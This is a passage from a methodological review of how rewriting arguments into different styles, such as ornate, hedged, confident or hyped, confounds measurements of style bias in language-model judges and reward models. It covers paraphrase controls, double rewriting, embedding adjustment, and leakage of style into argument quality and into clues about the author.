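The two rates are less precise than they appear. For example, the paper gives a standard error of 0.0012 for Qwen3.5-4B's substance recognition rate of 0.86. That number is the variance for 100 independent comparisons, $0.86 \times 0.14 / 100$. The standard error is its square root, about 0.035. For rates near 0.5 it would be about 0.05, so a difference such as 0.51 against 0.44 could easily be chance.

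In a separate analysis, Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared each ranking with that of the plain versions. Between the two rankings, 4.6% of the ideas in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top 30 changed. Because every idea in a ranking had the same style, a style that added one point to every score would not have changed the order. In a real competition, where only some proposals use that style, the same bonus could move those proposals above better ones.

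SciStyleBench also includes the versions of an idea needed to measure an interaction between overconfidence and flawed reasoning, although none of its three metrics measures it. The plain, overconfident, flawed, and both flawed and overconfident versions form a crossed design. Subtracting the effect of overconfidence on the sound version from its effect on the flawed version would show whether a confident tone helps hide bad reasoning.

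## Correcting for unintended changes made by rewriting

A language model that makes an argument more ornate may also fix its typos, merge two sentences and replace short words with long ones. A check of every claim can miss these changes because they don't alter the claims. But if they make the judge favor the argument, the experimenter will mistake their effect for an effect of ornament.

### What rewriters change without being asked

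Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had language models improve student essays and a set of very short arguments, then compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. The essays shrank by roughly 5% to 37%, while the short arguments grew by about 40%. The model they studied most closely, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, used more long words and often merged sentences. In one set of essays, it merged sentences an average of 7.8 times per essay but added only 0.3 sentences and deleted 0.7.

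In the same set, a classifier found an average of 8.9 fewer premises per essay after rewriting. Rewriting may have removed some premises, but the classifier labels whole sentences, so it counts two premises merged into one sentence as one. It is also right only about 77% of the time.

Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, though they agreed on only 66% of the texts. But the Llama model that wrote the rewrites did not appear to check the logic. One essay claimed, without properly explaining how, that GPS trackers can confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, and the rewrite kept the claim without explaining it. Rewriting can evidently make an argument more appealing without fixing its reasoning.

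Huber and Niklaus asked for improvements, but a more neutral instruction may not prevent unintended changes. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to improve every story, simply rewrite it, and improve it while preserving the author's voice. Across 13 features of style, the average change was 1.11 standard deviations for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite", where 0.8 counts as large. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change only to 0.76.

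All three models changed each of the 13 features in the same direction when told to improve or rewrite the stories. When told to improve them, for example, the models used 67% more commas and 31% fewer contractions. They also used words like "because" and "therefore" less often, even when told to preserve the author's voice. Losing these words may do little harm to a story, but in an argument they show which claims support which.

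More specific instructions can fail too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) report that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model was told to change the register of 15,705 pieces of advice while preserving their verdict, stance and depth. The median length rose from 51 to 116 words, and only 36.5% of the rewrites kept the original persona, such as a stoic or a pessimist.

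### Why the original is a poor baseline

Suppose that ornament adds 0.5 points to a judge's score, and that everything else the rewriter does adds 1 point. If the rewriter makes a plain argument ornate, ornament appears to raise the score by 1.5 points. If the rewriter makes an ornate argument plain, the score loses 0.5 points for style but gains 1 for the other changes, so ornament appears to lower the score by 0.5 points.

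Averaging the two results gives 0.5, the correct answer, only if the other changes help plain and ornate originals equally, and they may not. Van Nuenen found that contractions fell by 1.15 standard deviations in transcripts of speech but by only 0.11 in written recollections. If the ornate originals are sloppier than the plain ones, the rewriter will have more to fix in them.

### Paraphrase controls

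One remedy is to have the same model reword the plain argument without making it ornate. In the example, this paraphrase scores 1 point more than the original and the ornate rewrite scores 1.5 points more. Subtracting one from the other leaves the 0.5 points that ornament adds. (The Style Bias Index of Ji and colleagues uses a paraphrase in this way.)

The method assumes that the paraphrase and the ornate rewrite contain the same unintended changes. Van Nuenen's results partly support this, since "rewrite" and "improve" changed the stories in the same directions, but the size of the change depended on the instruction. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.60 standard deviations with "improve" and 0.78 with "rewrite", while for Claude it was 1.29 and 1.15. The safest approach is therefore to give both rewrites identical rules about what to preserve and change only the request about style. A control with stricter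 rules would probably contain fewer unintended changes, so subtracting it would leave some of them in the result.

A paraphrase also reflects the rewriter's style. If the rewriter makes everything more formal, a paraphrase is a poor control for a study of formality, because it already contains part of the change being tested.

The study of confident and hesitant research papers by Macharla Vasu and colleagues shows what a control can add. They had no neutral paraphrase, but their native-like and non-native-like rewrites can stand in for one. The same model wrote all four versions under the same rules about content, and these two have 2.3 and 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, close to the originals' 1.5. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were as follows:

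| Reviewer | Native-like | Non-native-like | High-confidence | Low-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The high-confidence versions scored about the same as the two stand-ins, and the low-confidence versions scored lower. These averages suggest that the models mostly penalize heavy hedging, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the models reward confident rhetoric.

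Two other results support the same conclusion. All six models rated the low-confidence versions significantly below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the high-confidence versions significantly above them. The team also edited hedges and boosters separately and tested three of the models. Adding hedges to the high-confidence versions lowered all three models' scores, while removing boosters had a smaller effect that was significant only for Claude.

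### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, turned the double rewrite, in which a model changes the style and then changes it back, into a method for testing reward models. They wanted to estimate an average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change, on average, if a text gained some attribute and nothing else about it changed:

$$\text{ATE} = \text{average of } \big[R(y(1)) - R(y(0))\big]$$

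Here $R$ is the reward model's score, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of one text with and without the attribute. Only one version normally exists, so a language model has to write the other. Let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ be a rewrite of text $y$ that adds the attribute and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ one that removes it. The two estimates of the effect for a single text are:

| | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
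|---|---|---|
| **Original has the attribute** | $R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ |
| **Original lacks the attribute** | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$ | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$ |

Averaging one column over all the texts gives that method's estimate of the average treatment effect. The double-rewrite column never uses the original's score.

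Reber and colleagues illustrate unintended changes with a film review full of scrambled words. They asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review starts with a vowel, but it also fixed the typos. Whether the first letter is a vowel should not affect a reward model's score.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
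| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the reward model's score. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The original and the rewrite of the rewrite both start with a vowel, so the 2-point gap between their scores measures the effect of the other changes made by rewriting. An experimenter can calculate this gap for any set of texts to see whether a correction is needed.

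Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of the original reviews both became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they used a positive-sentiment detector, which should ignore length, as the "reward model". As they made positive reviews more likely to be long, the simple comparison changed greatly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, but the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

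The expected answer in both tests was about zero, so a method that always returned zero would have passed them. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness, which should raise the reward. The double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant as Reber and colleagues strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity in the data, but nobody knows the true effect. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

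### Does rewriting twice make length bias disappear?

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than in simple comparisons of long and short texts, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One of the models had been designed to correct biases in another, including a bias toward length. Its improvement on length was smaller by the double-rewrite estimate than by the simple comparison.

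This doesn't contradict the 2024 results from RM-Bench, whose elaborate answers differed from the concise ones in more than length.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples that show how large the correction can be. In each, GPT-4o made an answer to a question longer or shorter and then reversed the change. The single-rewrite estimates of the effect of length average 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimates average 0.002, where the rewards range from about 0.08 to 0.17. All eight single-rewrite estimates are positive, while five of the double-rewrite estimates are positive and three are negative.

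But the second rewrite may not fully undo the first. For example, GPT-4o expanded a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives and then shortened it, but the shortened version still explains why a small drive is useful, which the original didn't. If this is common, the double rewrite compares long texts with fairly long ones, and part of the drop from 0.019 to 0.002 comes from testing a smaller difference in length. The experimenter should therefore measure the target attribute in both rewritten versions to see how much it differs.

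Some attributes have no clear starting value. In one case, GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes as positive and then as negative, because the data had no neutral category. The result was a question about folding clothes so that they are "annoyingly the same size".

### Two assumptions that arguments can break

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average if two assumptions hold. For ornament, the assumptions amount to this. Write a text's score as

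$$\text{score} = t(\text{ornament, fixed features}) + g(\text{changeable features})$$

The rewriter never alters the fixed features, such as the topic, but it may accidentally alter the changeable ones, such as typos. One assumption is that these accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The average of $g$ is then the same for the ornate and plain versions, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. The other assumption is that the effects of the accidental changes simply add to the effect of ornament, as the plus sign implies.

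Fixing typos probably satisfies the assumption about direction, because a model will fix them whether it is making the text plain or ornate. Adding and removing claims may violate it, because a model may add mentions of pensioners and schoolchildren when it makes the Westbrook argument ornate, and may delete such details when it makes an argument plain.

Suppose that ornament is worth 0.5 points and a new detail is worth 1 point, and that the rewriter adds a detail every time it makes a text ornate. The result depends on what it does when it makes a text plain:

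| When making a text plain, the rewriter | Estimate from plain originals | Estimate from ornate originals |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every detail | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Removes the details | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, a plain original gains a detail when it is made ornate and keeps it when it is made plain again, so the detail cancels when the two rewrites are compared. An ornate original gains the detail only in the second rewrite, when it is made ornate again, so the detail doesn't cancel. Experimenters should report the two estimates separately, as RATE allows. A gap between them can be a sign of this bias, but it can also mean that ornament affects the two groups of texts differently. In the second row, the two estimates are equal, but both are three times too high.

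Direction mattered in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, whose low-confidence rewrites were less factually consistent with the original papers than their high-confidence ones. Rewriting twice can't be relied on to remove such a difference. The better safeguard is to compare the claims in the two rewritten versions with each other and drop or repair any pair that doesn't match. (Even a perfect match can't remove an effect on quality that belongs to the style itself.)

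The assumption that effects add is also doubtful, because polish may help bad arguments more than good ones. That alone doesn't bias a test of ornament, because both versions of a bad argument get the same larger benefit, which cancels when they are compared. The estimate is wrong only if polish changes the effect of ornament itself. For example, a flourish might impress a judge in clean prose but look ridiculous among typos, and the double rewrite would measure its effect only in clean prose.

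The problem is more serious when the rewriter is changing the reasoning. Suppose valid arguments originally score 3 points more than invalid ones, and polish adds 0.2 points to valid arguments and 1 point to invalid ones. After rewriting, the gap is 2.2 points, which is the correct effect of reasoning for polished arguments but too low for arguments as people originally wrote them.

### Adjusting for other features of the text

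Instead of rewriting again, an experimenter can measure the unintended changes and adjust for them statistically. For length, the model might be

$$\text{ornate score} - \text{plain score} = a + b \times \text{extra words} + \text{error}$$

where $b$ is the effect of each extra word and $a$ is the effect of ornament when the two versions are equally long. This works only if the number of extra words varies from pair to pair. In the Northgate set, both ornate versions are exactly 19 words longer than their plain counterparts, so no calculation could separate the effect of ornament from the effect of length.

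The experimenter also has to decide which changes count as unintended. If ornament takes more words, adjusting for length removes part of the effect of ornament. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) suggests deciding in advance which features of a text must stay fixed and which a writer may change. For a university course description, the subject and prerequisites stay fixed, while the tone can vary.

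In principle, adjustment can also replace rewriting. Suppose someone collects existing hedged and confident arguments, and the hedged ones are more often about medicine. If the judge also gives medical arguments higher scores, topic is a confounder, meaning a feature related to both the style and the score. Comparing hedged and confident arguments on the same topic removes its influence. But texts differ in too many ways for anyone to list every confounder.

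Many researchers therefore use a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and adjust for the whole list. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) explain in *The Confounder Trap* that this can fail because an embedding detailed enough to capture the confounders usually captures the hedging too. Adjustment requires comparing hedged and confident texts with the same embedding, and when the embedding captures the hedging, no such texts exist.

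They measure the problem with propensity scores. A text's propensity score is the probability that it has the style in question, given its embedding. Useful comparisons need texts whose scores are well away from 0 and 1. For any cutoff $\alpha$ below one-half,

$$\text{share of texts with scores between } \alpha \text{ and } 1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}$$

where the error rate is that of the best possible classifier that predicts the style from the embedding. If that classifier is wrong only 1% of the time, at most 10% of the texts can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

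Deleting everything in the embedding that predicts the style is not the answer, because confounders also predict the style. In the example, it would delete the information about which arguments are medical. Neubrander and colleagues showed this in 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5. They summarized each text by its mixture of topics, then used propensity scores to weight the texts:

| Adjustment | Average error in the estimated effect |
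|---|---|
| None | 0.110 |
| Full summary of the text | 0.090 |
| Summary with all linear traces of the treatment erased | 0.110 |
| Summary made after deleting the words that define the treatment | 0.009 |

With the full summary, 99.98% of the texts had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. Neubrander and colleagues reduced this to 1.7% by first deleting the defining words, which they call masking. The masked summaries still recorded the topic but no longer revealed the treatment directly. Masking was less successful with real product reviews and simulated outcomes. In one setting with strong confounding, it reduced the average error only from 0.235 to 0.100.

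Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, face the same problem with texts generated for experiments. They alter a language model's internal activations to strengthen one feature of its writing, and acknowledge that other features change too. To correct for this, they predict each number in a text's embedding from the treatment, subtract the prediction and adjust for what is left. They prove that the remaining error is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ is how much the other features still differ between the two groups after adjustment, and $L$ is how strongly the outcome can respond to such differences.

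In simulations by Feldman and colleagues, this produced much smaller errors than adjusting for the full embeddings. But they built the simulated outcomes from the embeddings left after the subtraction, so confounders that the subtraction had removed couldn't affect the outcomes. This kind of erasure is safest in that situation.

Neubrander and colleagues also used masking to study whether companies were less likely to respond on time to heavily hedged complaints, using 8,000 complaints to a US consumer agency. Without adjustment, the rate of timely responses was 3.3 percentage points lower for hedged complaints. After masking and adjustment, it was 0.6 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −3.5 to 2.3, so hedging may have had no effect.

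Masking is harder to apply to arguments. It needs a list of the words that define the style, and no such list exists for ornament or irony. There is one for hedging, but hedging words can be part of the reasoning. Masking "probably" in the Westbrook argument would hide whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which is one of the things the experimenter must adjust for.

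## When a change of style also changes the quality of the argument

Leakage is a change of style that also changes an argument's real quality or gives evidence about that quality. Rewriting a text twice or adjusting for its other features can deal with accidental changes, such as a rewriter fixing typos while adding ornament. These methods help less when the unwanted change comes with the style itself. For example, making an argument sound more confident tends to make its conclusion a stronger claim.

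### Three kinds of leakage

The Westbrook argument concludes that the branch will probably lose visitors when it loses its evening hours, because most other branches did. A change of style could leak into its quality in three ways:

| What leaks | Restyled text | Can better rewriting remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A changed claim | "Westbrook will certainly lose visitors." | Usually |
| An added reason | "As the county's chief librarian has warned, Westbrook will probably lose visitors." | Yes, unless the style consists of giving reasons |
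| A clue about the author | "So, um, Westbrook will, you know, probably lose visitors." | No |

"Certainly" goes beyond the evidence, so a judge is right to mark that version down. A more careful rewriter could make the argument sound confident without strengthening its claim, as in "Make no mistake: Westbrook will probably lose visitors."

Citing the chief librarian adds a premise, as any appeal to an expert does, though it may look like decoration. If the librarian knows how people use libraries, the warning makes the conclusion more likely. The rewriter can delete the warning, or put it in both versions and change only the wording around it.

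The hesitant version makes the same claims as the original and gives the same reasons. But a reader who can't check the library's records may take the hesitation as a sign that the author hasn't checked them either. No rewrite can remove that sign without also removing the hesitant style.

Rewriting an argument often changes its claims even when nobody asks for more confidence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested whether language models preserve the certainty of a text when they summarize, simplify or reword it, and found that most tend to inflate it. In scientific communication, most of the change came with the first rewrite. In medical communication, it grew with each further rewrite, so putting a medical argument through a model twice could make the inflation worse.

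### From "30%" to "roughly 30%"

Cautious rewrites change claims in the other direction. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* tested 11 openly downloadable models on claims from scientific papers. Each claim came with a table or figure that supported it and an altered copy that refuted it. A language model, instructed not to change the facts, reworded the claims in several styles. The 11 models then judged each version ten times, and the researchers recorded how often each model answered that the evidence supported the claim.

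Cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to give this answer. The average increase was about 4 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and 6 points when it refuted the claim. Inserting a single cautious word, such as "approximately" or "seemingly", had a smaller effect in the same direction. The models' overall accuracy barely changed in most cases, because their confidence was usually high enough that a shift of a few points didn't reverse the verdict.

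A judge's preference for the more cautious versions could reflect either a bias toward cautious prose or good judgment, because the rewriter often changed the claim itself by turning figures like "30%" into "roughly 30%". A table that shows 31% refutes the first claim and supports the second, so a competent judge should accept the second more often.

To test this explanation, the researchers used a program to flag any rewrite with a hedge one or two words before a number, unit or comparison. It flagged 26% of the cautious rewrites. For the one model they analyzed this way, removing the flagged rewrites hardly changed the results. The increase fell from 6.2 points to 5.5 with supporting evidence, and from 4.5 to 4.4 with refuting evidence.

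However, the filter may have missed many other changes of meaning. The four people who checked the rewrites saw only cautious versions that had passed the filter, and they still found a changed meaning in 22% of their judgments. The remaining effect could therefore come from style, from changes the filter missed, or both.

A model supported a true claim in none of its ten answers before a cautious rewrite and in nine of ten after it. The original compared bacteria in "clinical samples" with "cultures by media". The rewrite changed "indicated" to "suggested", but it also made the comparison clearer by referring to bacteria "identified through culture media". The model may have supported the claim more often because the comparison was easier to understand.

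The checkers also had different standards. One found a changed meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Two people checked 109 of the claims, and they agreed on 79% of them. (The low agreement score of 0.25 partly reflects how rarely anyone found a change, since the score treats most agreement on a very common answer as luck. A measure less affected by this gave 0.71.)

The written guidelines show why people might disagree. They offered a sensible test for hard cases, which was whether any evidence could support one version and not the other. By this test, adding "approximately" to "20% better" changes the meaning. But according to the guidelines, changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" affects only the tone. A method that wins on eight datasets and loses on two arguably outperforms its rival but doesn't do so consistently, so by the guidelines' own test this change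 seems to affect the meaning too.

### Do hyped proposals have the same quality?

Ji and colleagues, whose benchmark tests how language models score restyled research proposals, asked people a broader question. Two annotators compared proposals with their rewrites and judged whether the scientific substance and the perceived scientific quality were the same. They settled disagreements without seeing how the language models had scored the proposals. Each row below covers 40 pairs:

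| Rewrite | Same substance | Same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Plain, without rhetoric | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Verbose | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Overconfident | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Grand narrative | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Grand narrative with novelty and applications | 87.5% | 82.5% |

The annotators found equal quality in 38 of the 40 paraphrases but only 33 of the 40 most hyped versions. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time, so these counts alone don't establish a difference. But stronger rhetoric is plausibly harder to add without changing the proposal. For example, the most hyped version emphasizes practical applications, and a new application is a reason to consider a proposal more significant.

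Even a small share of failed rewrites can affect the results. Suppose that 17.5% of the hyped versions are worse than the originals, and that a judge correctly scores each of these 2 points lower. The average score falls by 0.35 points, even though the judge ignored the style.

The annotators may also have been lenient. They found the same substance in 92.5% of the overconfident rewrites, but Ji and colleagues define these as versions that state their claims with greater certainty, so a strict check of every claim would presumably fail many of them.

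Pairs with the same substance but different quality are harder to interpret. Among the most hyped versions, 35 kept their substance, and at least two of those fell into this group. The rewrite may have made the proposal less clear, which is a real loss of quality. Or the annotators may have disliked the hype, in which case the human check had the bias it was supposed to rule out. Asking the annotators to name the claim or reason that changed would help separate these cases.

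### Styles that consist of giving reasons

Some instructions about style are really instructions about what evidence to use. In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) had language models write replies to opinions posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Their dataset, Counterfire, contains 32,000 replies, most of them from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Koala and retrained versions of two of these models. All of these models are now old.

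The models received the same post and the same list of evidence with one of three instructions:

- The plain style should focus on "using the evidence and being convincing."
- The reciprocity style should ask questions that draw out the reader's opinions or information.
- The justification style should report or check facts, find common ground, and provide "personal or statistical evidence with references."

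A model that follows the last instruction has to add reasons or present more of the ones it has. A judge that prefers the result may be responding correctly to better evidence. The human check of the style has the same problem, because the raters were looking for reasons, in the form of personal experiences, facts, links or other evidence.

One set of replies concerns a proposal that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children should sign a form accepting responsibility if the child dies. GPT-3.5's plain reply begins with the points that the cause of a death can be hard to determine and that some parents can't get or afford vaccines. The reciprocity reply contains questions about allergic reactions and how the contract would work. The justification reply starts with personal freedom. These are three different arguments against the proposal, so comparing them can't isolate an effect of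 style.

The justification instruction didn't reliably produce the intended style. On an automatic measure of justification, GPT-3.5's replies scored 0.24 with that instruction and 0.26 with the plain instruction. The content still changed. On a 0 to 1 measure of word overlap with a human's reply to the same post, the plain replies scored 0.33, while replies in each of the other two styles scored 0.17. Verma and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific details, though a reply can also share fewer words with a human's because it makes a different point.

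Verma and colleagues then had 1,879 people rank replies by persuasiveness. GPT-3.5's justification replies had an average rank of 2.56 (lower is better) and its reciprocity replies 2.93, but the paper's abstract says that people preferred reciprocity to evidence. Either preference could have come from the reasons given in the replies rather than their style.

*"Reasoning" with Rhetoric* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2025) describes a later version of the project, which revises existing counter-arguments into different styles and adds newer models such as GPT-4o. People preferred the restyled arguments to the models' original ones. Starting from an existing argument makes it easier to compare the versions claim by claim, but the quality of the argument can still change with the style if the requested style calls for evidence. The paper's subtitle refers to a "style-evidence tradeoff", which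 fits the view that style and evidence changed together.

An experimenter could use justification as a style by giving both versions the same evidence and changing only how they introduce it. One version might read "Nine of the ten branches lost visitors, according to the county's records" and the other "The county's records are there for all to see: nine of the ten branches lost visitors." Reciprocity is harder to use as a style because turning a statement into a question can remove part of the argument. For example, "Do you think a contract is the best approach?" doesn't claim that the contract is a bad idea.

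### Wording as a clue about the author

A rewrite can pass every check of its claims and reasons and still change what the judge infers about the author. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models evaluate job candidates' answers in hedged and confident versions with the same technical content. In one comparison, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged that seven of 11 confident answers met the threshold for basic understanding and explicitly praised five of them. It credited none of the hedged answers with clear understanding.

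The paper calls this a bias against hedging, but the models were assessing the candidates' competence as well as the content of the answers. People who know a subject may hedge less when they talk about it, in which case hedging is some evidence of ignorance. Hedging may also reflect politeness, or an accurate sense of how uncertain the answer is. The experiment shows that hedging lowered the ratings, but not how well hedging predicts what candidates know.

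Political scientists Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give a general account of this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They studied surveys that change one detail of an imaginary situation to measure its effect. If the survey calls a country a democracy, people also change their beliefs about where the country is, so any difference in their answers may come from the imagined location. The two versions are information equivalent only if they lead people to the same beliefs about everything else that matters.

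A hedged argument and a confident one can fail this test even if their claims match exactly, because the judge may infer different things about the author from the style, for example whether the author has checked the facts. The corresponding belief in the survey is about geography.

### Four ways that hesitant language could persuade

Sparks and Areni (2008), in *Style Versus Substance*, studied how readers respond to such clues. They had 118 business students read a testimonial for an imaginary computer scanner, presented as a word-for-word transcript of a man speaking. There was a fluent version and a hesitant one, which added 48 markers of what linguists call powerless language: 12 hedges such as "I guess", 30 hesitations such as "um" and "you know", and six questions such as "isn't it?" The term comes from courtroom research that linked these habits to speakers of lower social status.

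Sparks and Areni tested this change with both strong and weak arguments. In the strong version, the scanner took 5 to 10 seconds to scan a document, cost less than $200 and had a five-year warranty. In the weak version, it took 5 to 10 minutes, cost $300 and had a 30-day warranty. Half of the students had five minutes to read about 600 words, and the other half had 20 seconds.

The elaboration likelihood model, the theory that careful readers rely on arguments and hurried ones on cues, suggests four roles for hesitant language:

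- It could be an argument in its own right. If the man were selling lessons in public speaking, his hesitations would be a good reason not to buy them.
- As a cue, it could give readers a shortcut, such as "he sounds unsure, so he's probably wrong."
- It could bias the readers' assessment of the arguments by making them look for faults in what he says.
- It could distract readers from the arguments by making them think about the speaker.

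All four roles could make the testimonial less persuasive, so the ratings alone don't show which of them did. Sparks and Areni therefore varied the reading time and asked the students to list their thoughts. They made predictions for the cue, bias and distraction roles but did not test the argument role. The first row below gives the prediction that the same theory would suggest for the argument role.

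| Role | When it should matter most | What the readers' thoughts should show |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | With time to think | Readers give the wording as a reason to reject the product |
| Cue | Without time to think | Worse thoughts about the speaker, but no change in thoughts about the arguments |
| Bias on assessment | With time to think | Worse thoughts about the arguments, which account for the lower ratings |
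| Distraction | With time to think | More thoughts about the speaker and fewer about the arguments, with less difference between strong and weak ones |

The students rated the scanner on a scale from 1 to 7. Each average comes from 13 to 15 people:

| | Strong, 5 minutes | Weak, 5 minutes | Strong, 20 seconds | Weak, 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | 5.68 | 3.70 | 5.13 | 3.63 |
| **Hesitant** | 4.42 | 3.04 | 4.05 | 3.44 |
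| **Fluent minus hesitant** | 1.26 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 0.19 |

Hesitant language lowered the ratings whether or not the students had time to think. Hurried readers seem to have used the hesitancy as a cue, since they thought worse of the hesitant speaker but their thoughts about the arguments didn't change detectably. The effect on ratings also disappeared when Sparks and Areni adjusted for thoughts about the speaker. This adjustment is only suggestive, because disliking the scanner may lead a reader to criticize the speaker.

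There was good evidence that hesitant language distracted the students who had five minutes. It reduced their average number of thoughts about the arguments from 3.5 to 1.4 and increased their thoughts about the speaker from 0.7 to 2.9. It also made their thoughts less sensitive to argument quality. The balance of positive over negative thoughts was 4.3 higher for strong arguments than for weak ones when the speaker was fluent, but only 1.3 higher when he was hesitant.

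The scanner's ratings did not clearly follow the same pattern. With five minutes, the gap between strong and weak arguments fell from 1.98 points to 1.38, but a drop this size could easily be chance in such a small experiment.

The evidence for bias is weaker. Hesitation made thoughts about the strong arguments less favorable, as expected, but it made thoughts about the weak ones less negative. Sparks and Areni suggest that distraction may have hidden the bias, since readers can't form a lower opinion of arguments they aren't thinking about.

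They conclude that style seems more important than substance in this case, but their averages don't support that. Across both reading times, strong arguments raised the ratings by about 1.4 points and fluent language by 0.8. A different choice of arguments or hesitations could have changed either number.

Factors other than style could also affect the experiment's results. "It costs less than $200, I guess" is a weaker claim than "It costs less than $200." The added words make the text longer, which may matter to someone with 20 seconds to read it. Readers who prefer the strong version may just want the cheaper, faster scanner.

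### Error or reasonable inference?

Sparks and Areni offer another interpretation, based on the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's unimodel of persuasion. In this theory, cues and arguments are fundamentally alike, because both are information people can use to reach a conclusion. The main question is how much effort it takes to use them. Hesitation may have had a large effect because readers notice it easily. The instructions to consider whether the testimonial would suit an advertisement also encouraged them to think about the speaker.

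This leaves two ways to interpret a style effect that remains after every check of the claims and reasons. It may be an error, since both versions give the same support for the same conclusion. Or it may be a reasonable inference about things the judge can't see, such as whether the speaker has used the scanner.

Which interpretation is right depends partly on the question the judge is answering. The author's knowledge is irrelevant to whether the Northgate argument's conclusion follows from its premises, because the text settles that. The same is true of how strongly a stated set of evidence supports a conclusion. But a judge who is deciding whether to believe that Northgate lost visitors, and can't check the premises, has reason to care whether the author is reliable.

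A judge who has only 20 seconds, or who can't follow the logic, may have no better strategy than to use wording as a clue, even to validity. But a judge who does this hasn't assessed the reasoning, so an experimenter testing that ability should count it as a failure.

Where an inference from style is reasonable, it can still be too strong. Suppose that 60% of good arguments and 40% of bad ones are fluent, and the rest are hesitant. If wording is the only difference between two versions, then

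$$\frac{\text{odds that the fluent version is good}}{\text{odds that the hesitant version is good}} = \frac{0.6/0.4}{0.4/0.6} = 2.25$$

A judge who gives the hesitant version a 50% chance of being good should give the fluent one about 69%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A judge who gives it 90% has overreacted, because that multiplies the odds by 9. Even 69% may be too high, since the calculation assumes that fluency provides information that the content doesn't. If the content already shows how careful the author was, the multiplier should be closer to 1.

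The right ratio can also change over time. Qiu and colleagues found that the rhetoric in machine-learning papers became much stronger after 2023, largely because researchers were using language models to help them write. If 90% of good arguments and 90% of bad ones are fluent, the ratio is 1 and a judge can't use fluency to tell them apart. A judge who learned to trust polished prose when writing it took skill may keep trusting it after it has stopped being informative.

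A matched design can show that wording changed the verdict, and extra conditions can help explain why. The experimenter can ask one group of judges whether the conclusion follows and another whether they believe it. If style affects only belief, the judges may be drawing conclusions about the author. If it also affects their answers about validity, at least some of them are letting style influence a judgment that should depend only on the argument itself.

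Test designers can also describe the author. If both versions come from "the county's head of library statistics", hesitation should be weaker evidence about the author's expertise. Dafoe and colleagues found that giving such details reduces unwanted differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about less related matters. The judge might still think the head of statistics had been careless this time.

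Dafoe and colleagues also suggest describing a natural experiment, an event that assigns the feature independently of everything else. For hesitant language, the experimenter could tell the judge that a coin toss decided whether to insert "um" and "you know" into the transcript. The hesitations then carry no information about the speaker, so a judge who believes this and still treats them as signs of a weak argument is making an error. If the hesitations no longer affect the judge's ratings, the judge may have been using them as evidence before. But the announcement also reveals that the experiment is about hesitation, and that alone could lead the judge to ignore the hesitations.

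These comparisons cannot show whether fluent authors are more reliable. Matched pairs remove the link between wording and quality by design, because every argument appears in both styles. Measuring that link requires arguments in their authors' own words and an independent check of which ones are good.

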